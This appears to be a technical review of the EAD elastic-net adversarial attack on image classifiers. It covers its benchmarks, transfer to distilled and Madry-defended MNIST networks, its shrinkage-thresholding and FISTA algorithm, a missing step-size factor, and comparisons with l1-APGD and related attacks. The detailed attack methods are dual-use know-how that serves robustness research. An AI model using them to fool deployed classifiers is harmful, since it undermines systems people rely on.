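The trade-off follows the four-feature example up to a point. On MNIST the ℓ1 size levels off at about β = 0.01. On CIFAR-10 it reaches its lowest value at β = 0.005 and then rises, and for the hardest target classes it goes from 7.98 at 0.005 to 12.81 at 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinking and thresholding. Among perturbations that reach the target class, the one that minimises the penalties never gets a larger ℓ1 size when β goes up, so the solver must be missing the minimum.

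They chose β = 0.001 because it cut the ℓ1 size while keeping the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes comparable to those at β = 0. That comparison is fair for MNIST under the elastic-net rule, where the ℓ2 size rose from 1.95 to 2.00. But on CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 size grew by 28% and the ℓ∞ size more than doubled, from 0.045 to 0.097.

### Comparison with the attacks of 2017

The main experiment compares EAD with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with two gradient attacks, one that takes a single step and one that takes ten. Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 ImageNet photographs with nine wrong classes as targets. The gradient attacks need a size limit, so the experiment tried up to 1,000 limits per image and kept the smallest that worked. For the ten-step attack that meant 10,000 gradient computations, slightly more than EAD used. On ImageNet, with random targets and β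 = 0.001, the mean sizes over successful examples were:

| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| Ten-step gradient, ℓ1 | 77% | 526.4 | 1.609 | 0.054 |
| Ten-step gradient, ℓ∞ | 100% | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.010 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 69.5 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| EAD, ℓ1 rule | 100% | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

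EAD with the ℓ1 rule needed less than a fifth of the total change (ℓ1 distance) that Carlini and Wagner's attack made. But EAD's largest single change was about ten times as big, at roughly 75 of 256 brightness levels instead of 8. The gap in ℓ1 distance was smaller on the other two datasets, with EAD at 14.1 against 22.5 on MNIST and 6.1 against 13.6 on CIFAR-10.

As expected, each attack did best on the measure it was built to minimise. Chen and colleagues argue that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are insufficient for judging a network's robustness, since EAD succeeds every time despite its large sizes on both measures. The evidence for EAD is in the sizes of its perturbations. The 100% success rates mean little here because the networks had no defence and the attacks had no upper limit on size, so almost any competent attack would eventually succeed.

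The ℓ1 gradient attack used for comparison was also weak. It divides the whole gradient by its ℓ1 size, so it moves every feature in proportion to its derivative. It differs from the ℓ2 version only in step length, not direction, and on CIFAR-10 the two attacks' perturbations had nearly the same mean ℓ1 size (17.5 and 17.1). The reported cuts of 47%, 53% and 87% in ℓ1 size on the three datasets are therefore relative to an attack that does nothing to make its perturbations sparse.

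Stronger attacks came later. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) allows every attack the same 2,000 passes through the network and scores it by how close it comes to the smallest perturbations that any attack found. EAD ranked fifth among ℓ1 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scoring 70% and 90.7%, while the leaders scored 93.2% and 98%. A version of EAD from another software library scored only 53.3% on CIFAR-10, so a weak result for EAD may be due to the implementation.

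### How sparse were the perturbations?

Chen and colleagues never counted the changed pixels or features. They call ℓ1 a popular substitute for the ℓ0 size and infer sparsity from it. The effective support gives a rough check, though only an approximate one because these figures use the mean ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes:

| Dataset | Features per image | Carlini and Wagner | EAD, ℓ1 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
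| MNIST | 784 | 130 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1,207 | 98 |
| ImageNet (299 by 299) | 268,203 | 108,000 | 655 |

EAD's perturbations were clearly more concentrated, by a factor of 3 on MNIST and more than 100 on ImageNet. The number of features it changed is unknown, because tiny changes barely affect the effective support. EAD's effective support of 41 on MNIST is larger than the roughly 32 features that the saliency attack JSMA changed on average. The two attacks were tested on different networks, so this doesn't settle which is sparser, but the ℓ1 results give no reason to think that EAD would change fewer features.

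### Transfer to a distilled network

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. Chen and colleagues made theirs on an undefended MNIST network and tested them on a network trained with defensive distillation. This defence retrains the same network on the class probabilities that the original produced, and raises the softmax "temperature", the number that divides the logits, to 100. A higher κ should help the examples transfer, since one that fools the first network by a wide gap is more likely to fool the second.

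The best average success rate was 98.6% for EAD, at κ = 50, and 87.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, at κ = 40. The ten-step gradient attack, which has no κ, stayed below 2%. For the hardest target classes the lead was much wider, at 87% against 30.5%. The results for random targets, with EAD using the elastic-net rule, show where the lead comes from:

| κ | Carlini and Wagner: success | EAD: success | Carlini and Wagner: ℓ1 | EAD: ℓ1 |
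| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.3 | 28.4 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 49.6 | 40.2 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% | 61.3 | 52.3 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% | 70.9 | 66.2 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% | 82.1 | 75.6 |

At κ = 20 and 30, Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred slightly more often than EAD, though with larger changes. EAD transferred more often only at higher κ, where the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack starts to fall. Chen and colleagues attribute such falls to the optimiser failing to find an example with so wide a gap on the first network. EAD's lead is therefore probably due in part to a better search on the first network, and the results in the table don't distinguish this from better transfer. Still, at κ = 40 EAD succeeded more often with a smaller total change, so it has a real advantage for this pair of networks.

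MNIST is a poor dataset for learning much more than that. Chen and colleagues chose it because it needed the largest change per pixel of their three datasets. But the pixel values of an average MNIST digit sum to only about 100, so erasing the digit completely would take a perturbation with an ℓ1 size of about 100. The perturbations that achieved the 98.6% success rate had a mean ℓ1 size of 66 and a mean largest change of 0.98. With changes that large, some of the images may no longer clearly show the original digit, and the success rate doesn't measure how many. The target network also had the same architecture as the first and was trained on labels the first produced, which presumably makes transfer easier.

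Distillation was no longer a credible defence by then either. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, list its claimed accuracy as 99.06% when an attacker may change up to 112 features, and the best outside evaluation, by Carlini and Wagner in 2016, as 3.6%. EAD also attacked distilled networks directly and succeeded on 100% of images at every temperature from 1 to 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

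### Adversarial training with EAD's examples

The last experiment asks whether ℓ1 examples are useful in adversarial training, again on MNIST. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 training images and attacked each one towards all nine wrong classes, which gave 9,000 adversarial examples per attack. They added these to the training set with the correct labels and retrained the network. Both attacks still succeeded on every image with random targets, but they needed larger changes (EAD here uses the ℓ1 rule):

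| Examples added to training | Carlini and Wagner: ℓ1 | Carlini and Wagner: ℓ2 | EAD: ℓ1 | EAD: ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.46 | 1.97 | 14.11 | 2.21 |
| EAD | 26.11 | 2.47 | 17.04 | 2.65 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 24.97 | 2.47 | 15.49 | 2.63 |
| Both | 27.32 | 2.51 | 16.83 | 2.66 |

Adding either kind of example helped, but the evidence in the last row that the two complement each other is weak. Compared with the better of the two single methods, joint training raised the ℓ1 size of Carlini and Wagner's attack by 5% and the ℓ2 sizes by less than 2%, and slightly lowered the ℓ1 size for EAD. Elsewhere in the same paper, MNIST runs that should have been nearly identical differ by 3%. Joint training presumably also used twice as many adversarial examples, which alone might account for a small gain.

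A larger test in Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* supports the idea better. They generated fresh adversarial examples throughout training, while Chen and colleagues made theirs once, in advance. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker pick either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 16.4% accuracy, and one trained only against ℓ1 perturbations kept 53.1%. Training on whichever of the two was stronger for each image gave 61.1%, still about five points below the estimated best possible accuracy, which was based on two separate networks. On MNIST, where they combined ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the jointly trained network reached only about 50%.

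### The follow-up on Madry's network

Aleksander Madry's laboratory had trained an MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel and invited others to break it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, tested EAD against this stronger defence but dropped the limit. They made adversarial examples for 1,000 test images on a group of three undefended networks, then tried them on Madry's. They also tested Carlini and Wagner's attack and projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used to train Madry's network. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and clips the result back to a fixed ℓ∞ limit.

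With random target classes, EAD at κ = 50 succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack at its best setting and 68.5% for a tuned PGD attack. In the untargeted case, all three attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, but PGD's perturbations had a mean ℓ1 size of 270.5, while EAD's had a mean of 57.7.

The headline figure of 98.5% has the same problem as the distillation test, only worse. The targeted examples behind it had a mean ℓ1 size of 93, nearly the whole brightness of an average digit, and a largest change of 1. The low-confidence results are better evidence about sparse changes. In untargeted attacks at κ = 10, EAD succeeded on 39.9% of images with a mean ℓ1 size of 19, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 4.9% with a mean of 23. Raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased EAD's success at κ = 10 from 5.7% to 39.9% but made almost no difference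 at κ = 50. It makes sense that concentrating the change would help most when the total is small, since the network had learnt to withstand small changes everywhere.

Sharma and Chen conclude that ℓ∞ size alone is a bad measure of visible distortion, and they call the competition's limit unrealistic. As their main visual evidence, they compare EAD's images at κ = 10 with PGD's at a limit of 0.8, because the two have the same average ℓ∞ size. At that limit PGD may change all 784 pixels by up to 0.8, so its images are bound to look noisier. The comparison is also uneven because PGD fooled the network 99.9% of the time at that limit and EAD 39.9%. Matching the attacks by success rate would have been fairer, and the ℓ1 sizes suggest that EAD would still have done much better.

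The larger disagreement is over what counts as breaking the network. Madry's laboratory claimed robustness only to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so an example that turns a black pixel white is outside that claim. Sharma and Chen, in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, the workshop version of the paper, acknowledge that their results depend on relaxing the constraint. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar weakness in their own ℓ∞-trained network, whose accuracy fell to 11.3% under ℓ2 changes of size 2, and called it unsurprising given the training. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, describe the ℓ∞ defence as overfitted to its own measure, highly susceptible to ℓ2 and ℓ0 changes, and not much better than rounding every pixel to black or white. The follow-up shows how narrow the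 laboratory's claim was, but doesn't refute it.

Training against larger changes did not easily solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the network with limits from 0.1 to 1 on the size of the changes. With a limit of 0.3, it classified 98.16% of unaltered images correctly, but with a limit of 0.4, only 11.35%. That is exactly the share of the digit 1 in the MNIST test set, so the network apparently gave the same answer for every image. At 0.5 and above, no training method could work well, because an attacker can turn any image solid grey.

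The network's first layer helps explain both its strength and its weakness. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that the network uses only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these looks at a single pixel and outputs zero until the pixel passes a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so raising them by less than the threshold changes nothing, but a sparse attack can push a few pixels past it. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the derivative below the threshold is zero, so this network's own gradient doesn't show an attacker which pixels to raise. Sharma and Chen avoided that problem by making their examples on undefended networks.

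EAD can overestimate how much change a network withstands, even when the attacker runs it on the defended network itself, and the size of the error may depend on the defence. Brendel and colleagues ran EAD on Madry's MNIST network and compared it with their own attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Although they had tuned EAD's settings, its median ℓ1 size in the untargeted case was about five times as large as theirs. On the distilled MNIST network it was only 10% larger.

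## Solving the elastic-net problem by shrinkage and momentum

The elastic-net objective is meant to leave most features exactly unchanged, but ordinary gradient descent would almost never do that because of the ℓ1 penalty. The penalty's slope with respect to a feature's change is β for any positive change and −β for any negative one, however small. The slope is undefined at zero, where the attacker wants most of the changes to be.

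Suppose a feature should end up unaltered but its current change is 0.00025. With a step size of 0.01 and β = 0.01, the ℓ1 penalty moves the change by 0.0001 per step. Ignoring the other terms, the change goes to 0.00015, then 0.00005, then −0.00005, and then alternates between the last two values forever. Smaller steps make the oscillation smaller but don't end it. An image attacked this way can have a small ℓ1 size and still differ from the original in nearly every feature. The attacker could set the small changes to zero afterwards, but they may have been helping to fool the classifier, and any cutoff would be arbitrary.

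### The best value for one feature

Proximal gradient methods avoid this by using slopes only for the part of the objective that has them. For EAD that part is

$$g(x) = c\,f(x,t) + \|x-x_0\|_2^2.$$

The method takes a gradient step on $g$ to get proposed values $z$. It then replaces $z$ with the point in the box that best balances closeness to $z$ against the ℓ1 penalty. The proximal operator maps $z$ to this point.

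Both the penalty and the squared distance are sums with one term per feature, and the box limits each feature separately, so the problem splits into $d$ problems with one unknown each. For a feature with original value $x_0$ and proposed value $z$, the task is to find the $u$ between 0 and 1 that minimises

$$\tfrac12 (u-z)^2 + \tau\,|u-x_0|,$$

where τ is the weight of the penalty. Leave the box aside for a moment. To the right of $x_0$ the slope is $u - z + \tau$, which is zero at $u = z-\tau$. That point really lies to the right of $x_0$ only if $z - x_0 > \tau$. To the left of $x_0$, the same argument gives $u = z+\tau$, provided that $z - x_0 < -\tau$. If neither condition holds, the function rises in both directions from $x_0$, so the best value is $x_0$ itself. This is the step known as shrinkage-thresholding, and it produces exact zeros because a whole range of proposals leads back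 to the original value.

Clipping the shrunken value to the interval from 0 to 1 gives the exact minimum under the box constraint, so no further optimization is needed. A convex function of one variable falls until it reaches its minimum and rises afterwards, so if the minimum lies outside the interval, the best allowed value is the nearer endpoint.

Here is one such step for four features, with a threshold of 0.1:

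| Original value | After the gradient step | After shrinking | After clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1 |

The order of the two operations matters. If the last feature were clipped before thresholding, it would become 1, which is only 0.05 from the original, and thresholding would then return it to 0.95. A value of 1 is better by the criterion above, at 0.016 compared with 0.020 for 0.95.

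### The EAD loop

Repeating these two steps, gradient then shrinkage, gives ISTA. EAD uses FISTA, which adds momentum. Writing $S_\beta$ for shrinkage by β followed by clipping, and $\alpha_n$ for the step size, Chen and colleagues start with $x^{(0)} = y^{(0)} = x_0$ and repeat

$$x^{(n+1)} = S_\beta\big(y^{(n)} - \alpha_n \nabla g(y^{(n)})\big),$$

$$y^{(n+1)} = x^{(n+1)} + \frac{n}{n+3}\big(x^{(n+1)} - x^{(n)}\big).$$

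The second line moves the image a little further in the direction of its last step, and the next gradient is computed at that extrapolated point. The factor $n/(n+3)$ is 0 at the start, one half at $n = 3$ and 0.97 at $n = 97$. Each run has 1,000 iterations. The step size starts at 0.01 and falls in proportion to the square root of the number of iterations remaining.

EAD clips only $x$, so $y$ can leave the box. If a pixel has just risen from 0.9 to 1 in $x$, its value in $y$ can be nearly 1.1, and EAD then computes the network's gradient at a point that isn't a valid image. The final adversarial example still lies in the box, because EAD picks it from the values of $x$.

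Once the target class leads by κ, the two penalties pull the image back until the lead falls below κ and the loss becomes active again. This can happen many times in a run. Some overshooting is useful because each crossing gives EAD another successful example to choose from.

### What the convergence theory requires

Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published FISTA in 2009 for problems such as removing blur from a picture, and Chen and colleagues cite them for its optimal convergence rate. The theory measures how far the objective $F$ (the smooth part plus the penalty) still is above its lowest value $F^*$ after $n$ iterations. If $x^*$ is a minimiser, then

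$$F(x^{(n)}) - F^* \le \frac{L\,\|x^{(0)}-x^*\|_2^2}{2n} \;\text{ for ISTA},\qquad F(x^{(n)}) - F^* \le \frac{2L\,\|x^{(0)}-x^*\|_2^2}{(n+1)^2} \;\text{ for FISTA}.$$

After 1,000 iterations the FISTA bound is about 250 times smaller than ISTA's. EAD's factor $n/(n+3)$ is a common simplification of the original momentum formula and has the same 1/n² rate.

The bounds hold under conditions that EAD mostly breaks:

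- The smooth part must be convex. A neural network's logits are not convex functions of its input, so a run can settle in a poor local minimum.
- Its gradient must not change faster than $L$ times the distance moved. Many networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, and their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off.
- The step size must be at most $1/L$. For the squared ℓ2 term alone $L$ is 2, so steps of 0.01 would be more than safe. But the network's part gets multiplied by $c$, which the binary search can raise by factors of ten.
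- The threshold must equal the step size times the weight of the penalty.

The fourth condition would have been easy to meet, but even the linear four-feature classifier fails the second, because the gradient of $f$ jumps from the full weights to zero at the decision boundary, where the best perturbation lies. Momentum in EAD is therefore a heuristic, and the 1/n² rate doesn't bound how far EAD is from the optimum after its 1,000 iterations.

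### The missing step size

A gradient step of size α minimises the linear approximation of $g$ plus $\frac{1}{2\alpha}$ times the squared distance from the current point. Adding an L1 penalty of weight β gives a shrinkage threshold of αβ. In their proof, Chen and colleagues give the squared distance a weight of ½ whatever the step size, which is correct only for α = 1. Their equations therefore shrink by β, whereas the standard method shrinks by αβ. At the start, αβ is a hundred times smaller than β.

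To see which problem the printed equations solve, suppose the step size is fixed and the iterations have settled, so that another step changes nothing. The momentum term is then zero. For a feature that has risen above its original value, the gradient step and the shrinkage must cancel, so

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = \beta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

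For a feature at its original value, the derivative of $g$ with respect to that feature must lie between −β/α and β/α. These are the conditions for a minimum of $g(x) + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\|x-x_0\|_1$, so the iterations solve an elastic-net problem with an ℓ1 weight of β/α rather than β.

With β = 0.001, that weight is 0.1 at the start of a run. It rises as the step size falls, reaching 0.14 halfway through, 0.32 after 900 iterations and about 3.2 at the last one. The objective therefore changes throughout the run, and late in the run the shrinkage outweighs the gradient and pulls the image back towards the original. EAD still works because it keeps the best successful example from anywhere in the run.

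The four-feature classifier shows how much the factor can matter. With a true ℓ1 weight of 0.005, the best perturbation is about (0.37, 0.18, 0.09, 0.09), which changes all four features and is almost the same as the best perturbation without an ℓ1 penalty. Shrinking by 0.005 after steps of size 0.01 instead leads to (0.45, 0.10, 0, 0), the solution for a weight of 0.5.

Shrinkage also affects the binary search for $c$. At the start of a run the image equals the original, so the ℓ2 term has zero gradient and a feature moves only if $\alpha c$ times the derivative of $f$ exceeds β. If no feature moves at the first iteration, none ever will, because the image and its derivatives do not change while the step size falls. With β = 0.001 and the initial $c$ of 0.001, some derivative must exceed 100, so the first round or two of the search presumably do nothing on many images. At β = 0.05 the requirement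 is fifty times stricter, so $c$ must become very large before any feature moves, and the steps are then coarse. This may partly explain why the ℓ1 size on CIFAR-10 rose again at the largest β.

The software libraries Torchattacks and advertorch both implement the equations as printed, multiplying the gradient by the learning rate and then shrinking by β alone. Neither file has a comment about the missing factor. The front page of *EAD-Attack*, IBM's repository with the code for the original experiments, doesn't mention it either. IBM archived the repository in July 2024.

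The libraries also differ from the paper and from each other in ways that change the attack. By default, Torchattacks runs 100 iterations per round of the binary search with β = 0.001, and advertorch runs 10,000 with β = 0.01. Nine rounds therefore take at most 900 gradient computations in Torchattacks and 90,000 in advertorch. advertorch restarts from the original image in each round, while Torchattacks continues from where the previous round stopped. A benchmark that runs "EAD" with a library's defaults may be testing an attack quite different from the one published in 2017.

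### The test against the tanh substitution

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the elastic-net problem could be solved with a change of variables from Carlini and Wagner, who had removed the box constraint by writing each feature as $x = (1+\tanh w)/2$. Since tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1, any value of $w$ gives a valid feature, so they could run Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, on $w$. Shrinkage is not available in this form, because the penalty on $w$ now contains a tanh.

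They ran both methods with the same values of β, choosing the final image by the elastic-net rule. These are the mean ℓ1 sizes for random target classes, with success rates of at least 99.9% throughout:

| β | MNIST, tanh | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, tanh | CIFAR-10, EAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 | 13.62 | 13.39 |
| 0.00001 | 22.66 | 22.60 | 13.43 | 12.24 |
| 0.0001 | 23.11 | 20.98 | 13.64 | 10.40 |
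| 0.001 | 22.42 | 17.40 | 13.35 | 8.18 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 | 11.51 | 8.11 |

Changing β had little effect on the tanh method on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 only the largest value had an effect. AdaGrad, RMSProp and plain gradient descent gave similar results. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tanh substitution is inadequate for elastic-net optimisation, which they attribute to gradient-based methods being inefficient on a penalty with a kink.

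The sizes of the two penalties suggest a simpler explanation. At β = 0.01 on MNIST, the tanh perturbations had an ℓ1 size of 22.27 and an ℓ2 size of 2.03, so the ℓ1 penalty was about 0.22 and the squared ℓ2 penalty about 4.1. Even a perfect optimiser would have gained little by accepting a larger ℓ2 penalty to reduce the ℓ1 penalty.

On the objective as stated, with β = 0.01, the tanh method found better solutions than EAD. The sum of the two penalties is about 4.3 for tanh and 5.9 for EAD on MNIST, and 0.28 and 0.63 on CIFAR-10. (These figures are approximate because they square a mean ℓ2 size, but the gaps are too large for this to change which method has the lower total.) EAD's solutions are better only if the ℓ1 weight is much larger. With a weight of 1, which is β/α at the start of the run, the MNIST totals are 26.4 for tanh and 19.3 for EAD. This is good evidence that the original experiments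 also shrank by β rather than αβ.

A fairer comparison would match the ℓ1 weights. EAD at β = 0.0001 starts with a weight of 0.01, the same as tanh at β = 0.01. EAD's mean ℓ1 size is then 6% smaller on MNIST and 10% smaller on CIFAR-10, instead of 39% and 30%. Some of the remaining difference may come from the weight rising during the run.

Shrinkage still has the advantage of returning features exactly to their original values, a benefit that ℓ1 sizes don't measure. The tanh form has no mechanism for that, and it cannot represent a fully black pixel, since $x$ approaches 0 but never reaches it as $w$ goes to minus infinity.

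EAD is still as good an attack as its results show, because β is only a setting and the reported perturbations are real. But raising the step size tenfold also cuts the effective ℓ1 weight tenfold, so anyone tuning the step size is unintentionally tuning sparsity too. A programmer who corrects the threshold but leaves β at 0.001 will get something close to Carlini and Wagner's attack, because the corrected version would need a β at least a hundred times larger.

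### From a penalty to a budget

The same shrinkage also solves the problem of an attacker who wants to raise the loss as far as possible within a fixed ℓ1 limit ε. Projected gradient descent does this by taking a gradient step and then projecting the result onto the allowed set, which moves it to the closest allowed point.

The closest point under an ℓ1 limit minimises

$$\tfrac12\|u-z\|_2^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \|u-x_0\|_1 \le \varepsilon.$$

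A standard way to handle such a constraint is to add a penalty of λ per unit of total change, then find the λ at which the solution uses exactly ε. For a given λ, this is the problem above with τ = λ, so the solution is shrinkage by λ. Projection therefore uses the same shrinkage as EAD, but it chooses the threshold to give a total change of ε instead of fixing the threshold in advance.

The box is now harder to handle, because the limit applies to the total size of the changes across all features. In the example above, the gradient step proposed changes of 0.22, 0.07, −0.20 and 0.20. If the limit is 0.32 and there is no box, the right threshold is 0.1, which leaves changes of 0.12, 0, −0.10 and 0.10. Clipping to the box then cuts the last change to 0.05, because that feature started at 0.95. The total is now 0.27, so 0.05 of the limit is unused.

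The exact projection accounts for the box when computing the threshold. Here the threshold is 0.075, and the changes are 0.145, 0, −0.125 and 0.05. Their absolute values add up to 0.32.

Croce and Hein prove that this happens generally. Projecting and then clipping never gives a perturbation with a larger ℓ1 size than the exact projection does, and under mild conditions it gives a strictly smaller one. Two earlier ℓ1 attacks, including Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE, used this approximation, so they could not reach part of the set they were meant to search. The exact and approximate projections both take time proportional to $d \log d$, essentially the time to sort the features.

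Shirian and colleagues extended the formula in 2026 to include a cap on the change in each feature. The cap narrows each feature's allowed range, and a one-dimensional search finds the threshold. They also tested running an ordinary ℓ1 attack and clipping the finished perturbation to the cap. Projecting at every step gave a success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping at the end, because the attack could move the change lost to the cap onto other features.

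### How ℓ1-APGD works

Croce and Hein built ℓ1-APGD on the exact projection. At each step it picks the features with the largest derivatives, moves each of them by the same amount in the useful direction, and projects. The user sets no step size. The attack adjusts two quantities by itself, once every 4% of the iterations:

- The number of features per step starts at a fifth of all features. It is afterwards the number of features changed in the best perturbation so far, divided by 1.5.
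- The step size starts at ε. If the number of features per step has fallen by less than 5% since the last adjustment, the step size shrinks by a factor of 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it returns to ε, and the search restarts from the best point so far.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 12, the first step changes 614 features by about 0.02 each. Steps with the theoretically recommended sparsity, around 2ε features, would make progress too slowly for a run of 100 iterations. Dense early steps make faster progress, and later steps refine the result. The rules don't require the final steps to change around 2ε features, but Croce and Hein observed that on average they did.

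The third idea is to start the search in a larger ℓ1 ball and then shrink it. The points with the highest loss probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, where they can take many iterations to find. These points lie well inside the larger ball, where the optimiser can move freely. The attack spends 30% of its iterations with a limit of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε, and the last 40% with ε, projecting onto the smaller set at each change.

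Croce and Hein added the exact projection to each attack, including SLIDE, and it helped in almost all cases on two CIFAR-10 networks. The adaptive steps helped more. With 25 iterations, ℓ1-APGD beat the older projected-gradient attacks run for 100.

### EAD and ℓ1-APGD on the same networks

Croce and Hein ran EAD, ℓ1-APGD and several other attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images and an ℓ1 limit of 12. EAD had 9,000 iterations per image. SLIDE and the boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues each had ten runs of 100, and so did the full version of ℓ1-APGD, which splits its runs between two losses. The last column gives a single run of ℓ1-APGD with 100 iterations. The entries are robust accuracies in per cent for four of the networks, so lower means a stronger attack:

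| Network trained against | EAD | SLIDE | Boundary attack | ℓ1-APGD, 10 runs | ℓ1-APGD, 1 run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 changes | 63.3 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes | 50.1 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 46.5 | 49.7 |
| ℓ2 changes | 36.4 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| ℓ∞ changes | 26.2 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 13.1 |

Ten runs of ℓ1-APGD beat EAD on all 12 networks, by 2.6 to 17.9 points. Even a single run of 100 iterations beat EAD, which used 9,000, on nine of the 12.

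EAD tries to make the perturbation small, and its ℓ1 size is checked against the limit of 12 only afterwards, while ℓ1-APGD targets that limit from the start. This reasonably explains why EAD trails by a few points, but not why the gap is 3 points on the network trained against ℓ1 changes and 18 on the one trained against ℓ∞ changes. On the second network, EAD also did slightly worse with 1,000 iterations per round (26.2%) than with 100 (25.1%), so its weaker result wasn't due to a lack of computation.

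The exception for ℓ1-APGD among the 12 networks was one whose defence makes the gradients useless without making the network robust. A random search without gradients lowered its robust accuracy to 20.2%, compared with 22.5% for SLIDE, 27.2% for ℓ1-APGD, 34.4% for EAD and 59.3% for the boundary attack. For this reason ℓ1-AutoAttack, the test Croce and Hein recommend, combines ℓ1-APGD with a random search and one other gradient attack. The ensemble lowered this network's robust accuracy to 16.9%.

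Weak ℓ1 attacks had made some defences look much more robust than they were. One had a reported robust accuracy of 59.63%, which ℓ1-AutoAttack reduced to 7.6%. However, taking the worst result per image from five older attacks, including EAD, gave a lower robust accuracy than ℓ1-AutoAttack in four of the 12 cases, by at most 0.7 points and with more than twice the computation. One of these differences, 0.6 points, was on the network that Croce and Hein had trained with ℓ1-APGD, which they suspect slightly overfitted to their own attack.

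Before that network, training against ℓ1 changes had tended to fail. An earlier CIFAR-10 network trained with a standard ℓ1 attack had less than 8% robust accuracy at the same limit. The network trained with ℓ1-APGD reached about 60%, roughly 8 points above the next best network, though its training attack took only ten steps. Croce and Hein hypothesize that the standard attack keeps producing perturbations of about the same sparsity, so the network learns to resist only those. They did not test this and left it to others.

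More recent results are less one-sided. In 2026, Shirian and colleagues attacked six normally trained networks with ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN-ℓ1, which adjusts its limit on perturbation size as it searches for the smallest perturbation. ℓ1-APGD had the highest success rate on the four CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, between 96% and 97.5%. On an ImageNet convolutional network, FMN-ℓ1 led by less than one percentage point. But on an ImageNet vision transformer, FMN-ℓ1 succeeded on 76.0% of images, SLIDE on 71.1% and ℓ1-APGD on 63.5%.

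When Shirian and colleagues limited each feature's change to 4 of 255 brightness levels, ℓ1-APGD's success rate on the transformer rose to 67.3%. The limit only removes options, so a perfect optimiser could not do better with it, and the search without it must be missing some successful perturbations. They interpret such cases as a limitation of the optimiser with finite computation, and a user testing a transformer should probably not rely on ℓ1-APGD alone.

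### Thresholding by count

The proximal approach also works, up to a point, when the penalty is the number of changed features itself. Let each changed feature cost τ, whatever the size of its change. A feature with proposed value $z$ then has two sensible options. It can keep $z$ and pay τ, or go back to $x_0$ and pay $\frac12(z-x_0)^2$ for the distance. Keeping $z$ is better when

$$|z-x_0| > \sqrt{2\tau}.$$

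This is hard thresholding, which removes small changes, as shrinkage does, but leaves large ones at full size. With τ = 0.005 the cutoff is 0.1, and the four features in the example become 0.72, 0.5, 0.30 and 1, whereas shrinkage gave 0.62, 0.5, 0.40 and 1.

Clipping after thresholding is no longer exact, though, because the function being minimised isn't convex. Suppose the gradient step had taken the last feature from 0.95 to 1.07. The change of 0.12 is above the cutoff, so thresholding and then clipping would put the feature at 1. The function's value there is 0.0025 for the distance from 1.07 plus 0.005 for changing the feature, or 0.0075. Its value at 0.95 is lower, at 0.0072, so the feature should go back to 0.95. The correct rule clips first and then compares the function's values at the clipped and original points.

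With a fixed budget instead of a penalty, the attacker computes how much closer to $z$ changing each feature brings the input, keeps the changes with the largest gains and resets the other features. For a budget of k pixels, the attacker adds up the gains of each pixel's three colour channels and keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest sums. Each step is exact and takes little compute, but the problem is still NP-hard, and the steps together may not lead to the best support.

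Hard thresholding gets stuck more easily than shrinkage. Suppose an attack on the four-feature classifier has raised the second, third and fourth features by 0.5 each, which removes the whole margin of 2. Raising only the first feature by 0.5 would do the same with one change instead of three. Under a pure count penalty, however, the attack can't make that switch. The loss is flat once the classifier is wrong, so no gradient moves the first feature, and the three changes are too large for the threshold to remove. An ℓ1 penalty would keep shrinking the three changes until the classifier was right again, and then the first feature, with its larger weight, would start to replace them.

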